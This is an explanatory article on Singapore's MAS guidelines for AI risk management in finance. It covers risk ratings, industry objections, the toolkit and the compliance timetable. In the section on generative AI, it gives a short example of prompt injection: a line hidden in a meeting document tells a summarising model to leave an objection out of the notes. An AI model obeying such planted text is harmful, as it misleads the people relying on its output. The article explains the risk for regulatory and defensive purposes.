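The firm then has to identify where it uses AI, which requires a definition that every department applies in the same way and an accurate, up-to-date inventory of all its uses. This is difficult because AI is often built into ordinary software. A bank might buy a document storage system and discover a year later that an update has added a chatbot.

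Next, the firm rates the risk materiality of each use, meaning how much harm it could do. MAS proposed three dimensions for this rating: impact (what happens to customers and the firm if the system fails), complexity (how hard the system is to understand) and reliance (how much the firm depends on its output).

The rating determines how strict the controls on a system should be throughout its life. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* lists controls covering data management, fairness, explainability, human oversight, suppliers, testing, monitoring and change management. Monitoring includes early warnings when a system starts to behave differently and the ability to turn it off, according to Fintech News Singapore. Firms must also decide which updates are big enough to require validating the system again.

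Finally, a firm needs enough people who understand the technology and the business, including data scientists, risk specialists and model validators. It should not assume that its vendors will fill every gap.

### A loan model and a meeting summariser

Suppose a bank has two AI systems. One uses logistic regression, the simple method behind MAS's own misconduct score, to approve or refuse personal loans automatically. The other uses a large language model to turn recordings of internal meetings into notes. The table scores each system from 1 (low) to 3 (high). The scores, and the idea of adding them up, are invented for illustration.

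| Dimension | Loan-approval model | Meeting summariser |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | 3: errors deny people credit or lose the bank money | 1: errors mostly waste time |
| Complexity | 1: a few factors with visible weights | 3: nobody can fully trace how it produces a sentence |
| Reliance | 3: most decisions involve no human | 1: people who attended can correct the notes |
| Total | 7 | 5 |

The loan model needs most of the controls. Before launch, the bank should check that the borrowers in its past loan records resemble the people now applying, and compare refusal rates across groups of customers. Someone who did not build the model should test it. The bank should be able to tell a refused applicant the reason, and let an employee reconsider the case. After launch, it should watch whether borrowers default more often than the model predicted. The bank also needs a way to process applications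 if it has to switch the model off.

The summariser needs only a rule on which meetings staff may record, a check on where the supplier keeps the recordings, and an instruction to read the notes before relying on them. The draft may not require all of these. According to ASIFMA, the draft excludes some light uses, such as summarising research papers, and suggests that firms need only basic policies for AI that is not integrated into their business processes. But a footnote implies that the life cycle controls may still apply, and ASIFMA asked MAS to clarify.

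These ratings depend on how the software is used, so they can change without any change to the code. If the bank's credit committee started treating the notes as the official record of its lending decisions, an omitted objection could matter a great deal, and the ratings for impact and reliance would both rise.

### Generative AI and agents

Generative AI tools such as the summariser need separate attention. Techgoondu (2025), a technology news site that called the document possibly MAS's most comprehensive policy paper on AI, reports that MAS named several risks, including prompt injection and data poisoning. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material the model reads. For example, a document shared at the meeting could contain a line telling the model to leave a certain objection out of the notes. Data poisoning means corrupting the data that the model's answers depend on.

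MAS also warned that customer data could leak to outside generative AI tools and that using these tools could infringe copyright. If the meeting concerned a named client's debts, sending the recording to an outside provider could do real harm even if the notes were perfect, so the score of 1 for impact would be too low. Hogan Lovells also lists hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact, among the risks that prompted the draft.

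The draft covered AI agents, which are systems that carry out a series of steps on their own, such as comparing bills and paying them. ASIFMA said the draft classed all agents as complex but still appeared to rely on assumptions from traditional machine learning. Testers can compare a traditional model's prediction with what happened, but an agent chooses each step in response to the last one, so there are far more possible outcomes to test.

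ASIFMA also wanted guidance on how risks build up when several agents work in a chain. If five agents each complete their step correctly 98% of the time, their errors are independent, and none catches another's mistakes, the whole chain is right only about 90% of the time (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904). A reviewer who approved each agent separately would miss this higher error rate.

### The industry's objections

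The consultation closed on 31 January 2026. ASIFMA, which has about 150 member firms, sent its response the day before. It supported the overall approach but disputed many of the details.

Most of its members did not want complexity to be a main dimension of risk. They argued that a simple model can seriously harm customers, while a sophisticated internal tool may do little harm. For example, the bank's loan model scores 7 and its other system scores 5 when complexity is counted, but they score 6 and 2 on impact and reliance alone.

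There is still a case for including complexity, because staff can inspect a simple model and see why it failed, while a complex one can go wrong in ways nobody thought to test. Complexity is therefore a better guide to how thoroughly a firm should test a system than to how much damage the system could do. ASIFMA's proposal to treat it as a secondary factor seems about right.

ASIFMA also complained about the inventory, saying that a full record of every use would be an immense burden and might discourage firms from adopting AI. It was unclear whether five agents running on one system would need one entry or five. ASIFMA suggested short entries for low-risk uses. That would keep most of the benefit, since a firm has to list a use before it can rate its risk but does not need full details of a low-risk one.

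The hardest dispute was over suppliers' AI. The draft covered AI that a firm buys, AI that its suppliers use in their own work, and AI that they add to a service later. If a supplier disclosed too little, the firm might have to do extra testing. Most firms in ASIFMA wanted to limit the scope to AI they had bought themselves, because they cannot test a system that runs entirely inside another company. But a bank's customers have no contract with that company. If the bank were not responsible for the system, a borrower who was refused a loan might have nobody to complain to, and a bank could avoid the rules by outsourcing the decision.

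ASIFMA raised several other points:

- Firms should be able to use existing committees, including regional or global ones, and the senior officer in charge should not have to be based in Singapore.
- MAS should explain when it expects a "kill switch" that disables a system at once, and when a firm can limit the system or route work elsewhere.
- Firms cannot always reproduce an AI system's results exactly, so MAS should look at whether they can audit the methods.
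- MAS should define which personal attributes its fairness expectations protect, and say how to handle data that can stand in for them.

The kill switch matters especially to banks because switching off AI that is built into a payment service causes an outage if the bank has no fallback. MAS has penalised DBS for outages.

ASIFMA also complained about the draft's tone, saying it dwelt on risks, mentioned benefits only briefly and could give the impression that MAS discouraged AI. Ho's statement had mostly emphasised the benefits.

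### The toolkit made with 24 partners

While MAS was still considering the responses, it announced the AI Risk Management Toolkit on 20 March 2026. The toolkit came out of the second phase of Project MindForge, MAS's joint AI project with the industry. According to Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), a consortium of 24 banks, insurers, capital markets firms and other partners developed it. It covers traditional AI, generative AI and agents.

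The toolkit's two main parts are a handbook on putting AI risk management into practice and a supplement of case studies on what firms tried, what they found difficult and what they learned. Crowdfund Insider's *Singapore’s MAS Rolls Out AI Risk Toolkit* reports that the handbook follows the same four areas as the draft guidelines: oversight, risk management, the AI life cycle, and the skills and infrastructure that support them. MAS said it would update the handbook periodically.

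MLex's *Singapore rolls out AI risk management toolkit for financial institutions* (2026) adds that MAS planned a working group to help firms adopt the toolkit and to study newer risks, such as those from AI agents. Rajah & Tann Asia, a law firm, notes that a committee of the Association of Banks in Singapore published a separate handbook on 24 March.

The toolkit partly meets a request from ASIFMA, which had accepted a 12-month transition on condition that MAS supplied checklists, toolkits and templates. That request cannot have prompted the toolkit, because a consortium of 24 could hardly have written it in seven weeks. ASIFMA had also asked for templates tailored to smaller firms. The consortium's members were leading companies, so their case studies may be less useful to a fund manager with ten employees.

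### The final guidelines and what changed

The final AI Guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026) cites MAS's report that respondents expressed "strong support" for an approach based on principles and proportionate to risk. ASIFMA's letter fits that description, but ASIFMA also wanted considerable changes.

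The clearest change is in the timetable. MAS had proposed 12 months for everything, and ASIFMA had suggested a longer or phased schedule. Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, gives the result:

| Expectations | Date they take effect |
|---|---|
| Oversight and risk management systems | 7 October 2027 |
| Life cycle controls and capabilities | 7 October 2028 |

Compliance Week's *Singapore regulator tells financial firms to tighten AI oversight* (2026) gives only the 2027 date, which makes the deadline look stricter than it is. Firms get an extra year for the life cycle controls, which included most of the draft's expectations about suppliers. The extra year probably does not cover the inventory, which the draft treated as part of risk management systems, although ASIFMA had wanted to phase that in too.

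The order is sensible because a firm has to find and rate its AI before it can choose the right controls. It also means that in late 2027 a bank could know that a loan model was high-risk and still have a year before MAS expected the bank to have the new controls in place. Existing rules on technology risk and outsourcing would apply in the meantime.

MAS appears to have kept its position on suppliers. CNA reports that firms are accountable for AI in the services they deliver, including AI that third parties develop, operate or provide. This accountability is broader than the limit ASIFMA proposed, although firms may still be able to apply lighter checks where the risk is low.

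The outcome of the other objections is less clear. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) summarises the guidelines as four expectations: clear accountability, management of risk across the life cycle, management of third-party AI, and application in proportion to risk. This summary would fit the guidelines equally well whether they kept or dropped complexity and the new committee.

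The final guidelines cover AI agents, but Tan reports that MAS will consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance would be useful. By then, firms will already be preparing for the October deadline, and some will be using agents.

### Who handles AI at MAS

Ho spoke for the draft, but Alan Lim, who heads MAS's Financial Infrastructure and AI Office, seems to have handled the consultation. ASIFMA addressed its response to him. This suggests that the work extended beyond the supervisors who report to Ho, but the letter does not show who wrote the guidelines or decided what to change.

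Lim also has a job promoting AI. On 3 November 2026 he became interim chief executive of the Future of Finance Institute, which MAS had announced in June. *MAS’ Future of Finance Institute starts operations with AI focus* (Tan, 2026) reports that the institute will bring firms together to share experience of AI, develop good practices for agents and strengthen risk management. MAS's notice, *Future of Finance Institute Commences Operations, Starting with AI in Finance* (2026), says the institute aims to speed up the adoption of new financial technologies.

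Holding both roles will let Lim hear early which expectations firms find unworkable, but it could also make MAS reluctant to press a firm whose AI project it has encouraged. Ho's position offers some protection against this because the officials who supervise individual banks and insurers report to her, not to the institute.

Managing Director Chia Der Jiun sets the overall direction and has recently spoken mostly about AI agents. In July 2026, MAS was working with the industry on safeguards for them under BuildFin.ai, its programme for responsible AI in finance (Lim, 2026, *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents*). On 19 November, Chia made safe agents one of the two themes of *Advancing the Future of Finance* (2026), his keynote at the Singapore FinTech Festival.

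Chia said many financial institutions had yet to set terms or channels for AI agents to use their services. *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds* (Tan, 2026) describes MAS's plan for a "Know Your Agent" protocol, which would help a firm establish an agent's identity, authority and mandate. For instance, if an agent asked a bank to pay a S$5,000 invoice, the bank would need to know whose agent it was and whether the customer had authorised it to spend that much.

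The day before Chia's speech, MAS's chairman, Gan Kim Yong, linked this work to government policy by announcing three National AI Missions for financial services. They cover preventing financial crime, financing small and medium-sized businesses, and making transactions by AI agents safe (Gan's *Ministerial Keynote* (2026)). MAS and the institute announced joint initiatives to support the missions the same day. The separate taskforce for which Vincent Loy has spoken handles cyber threats from AI.

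Ho's role will grow when the guidelines take effect in October 2027. The supervisors under her will then have to judge whether a bank's inventory is complete, whether its ratings are accurate, and whether a small insurer's lighter controls are proportionate or inadequate.
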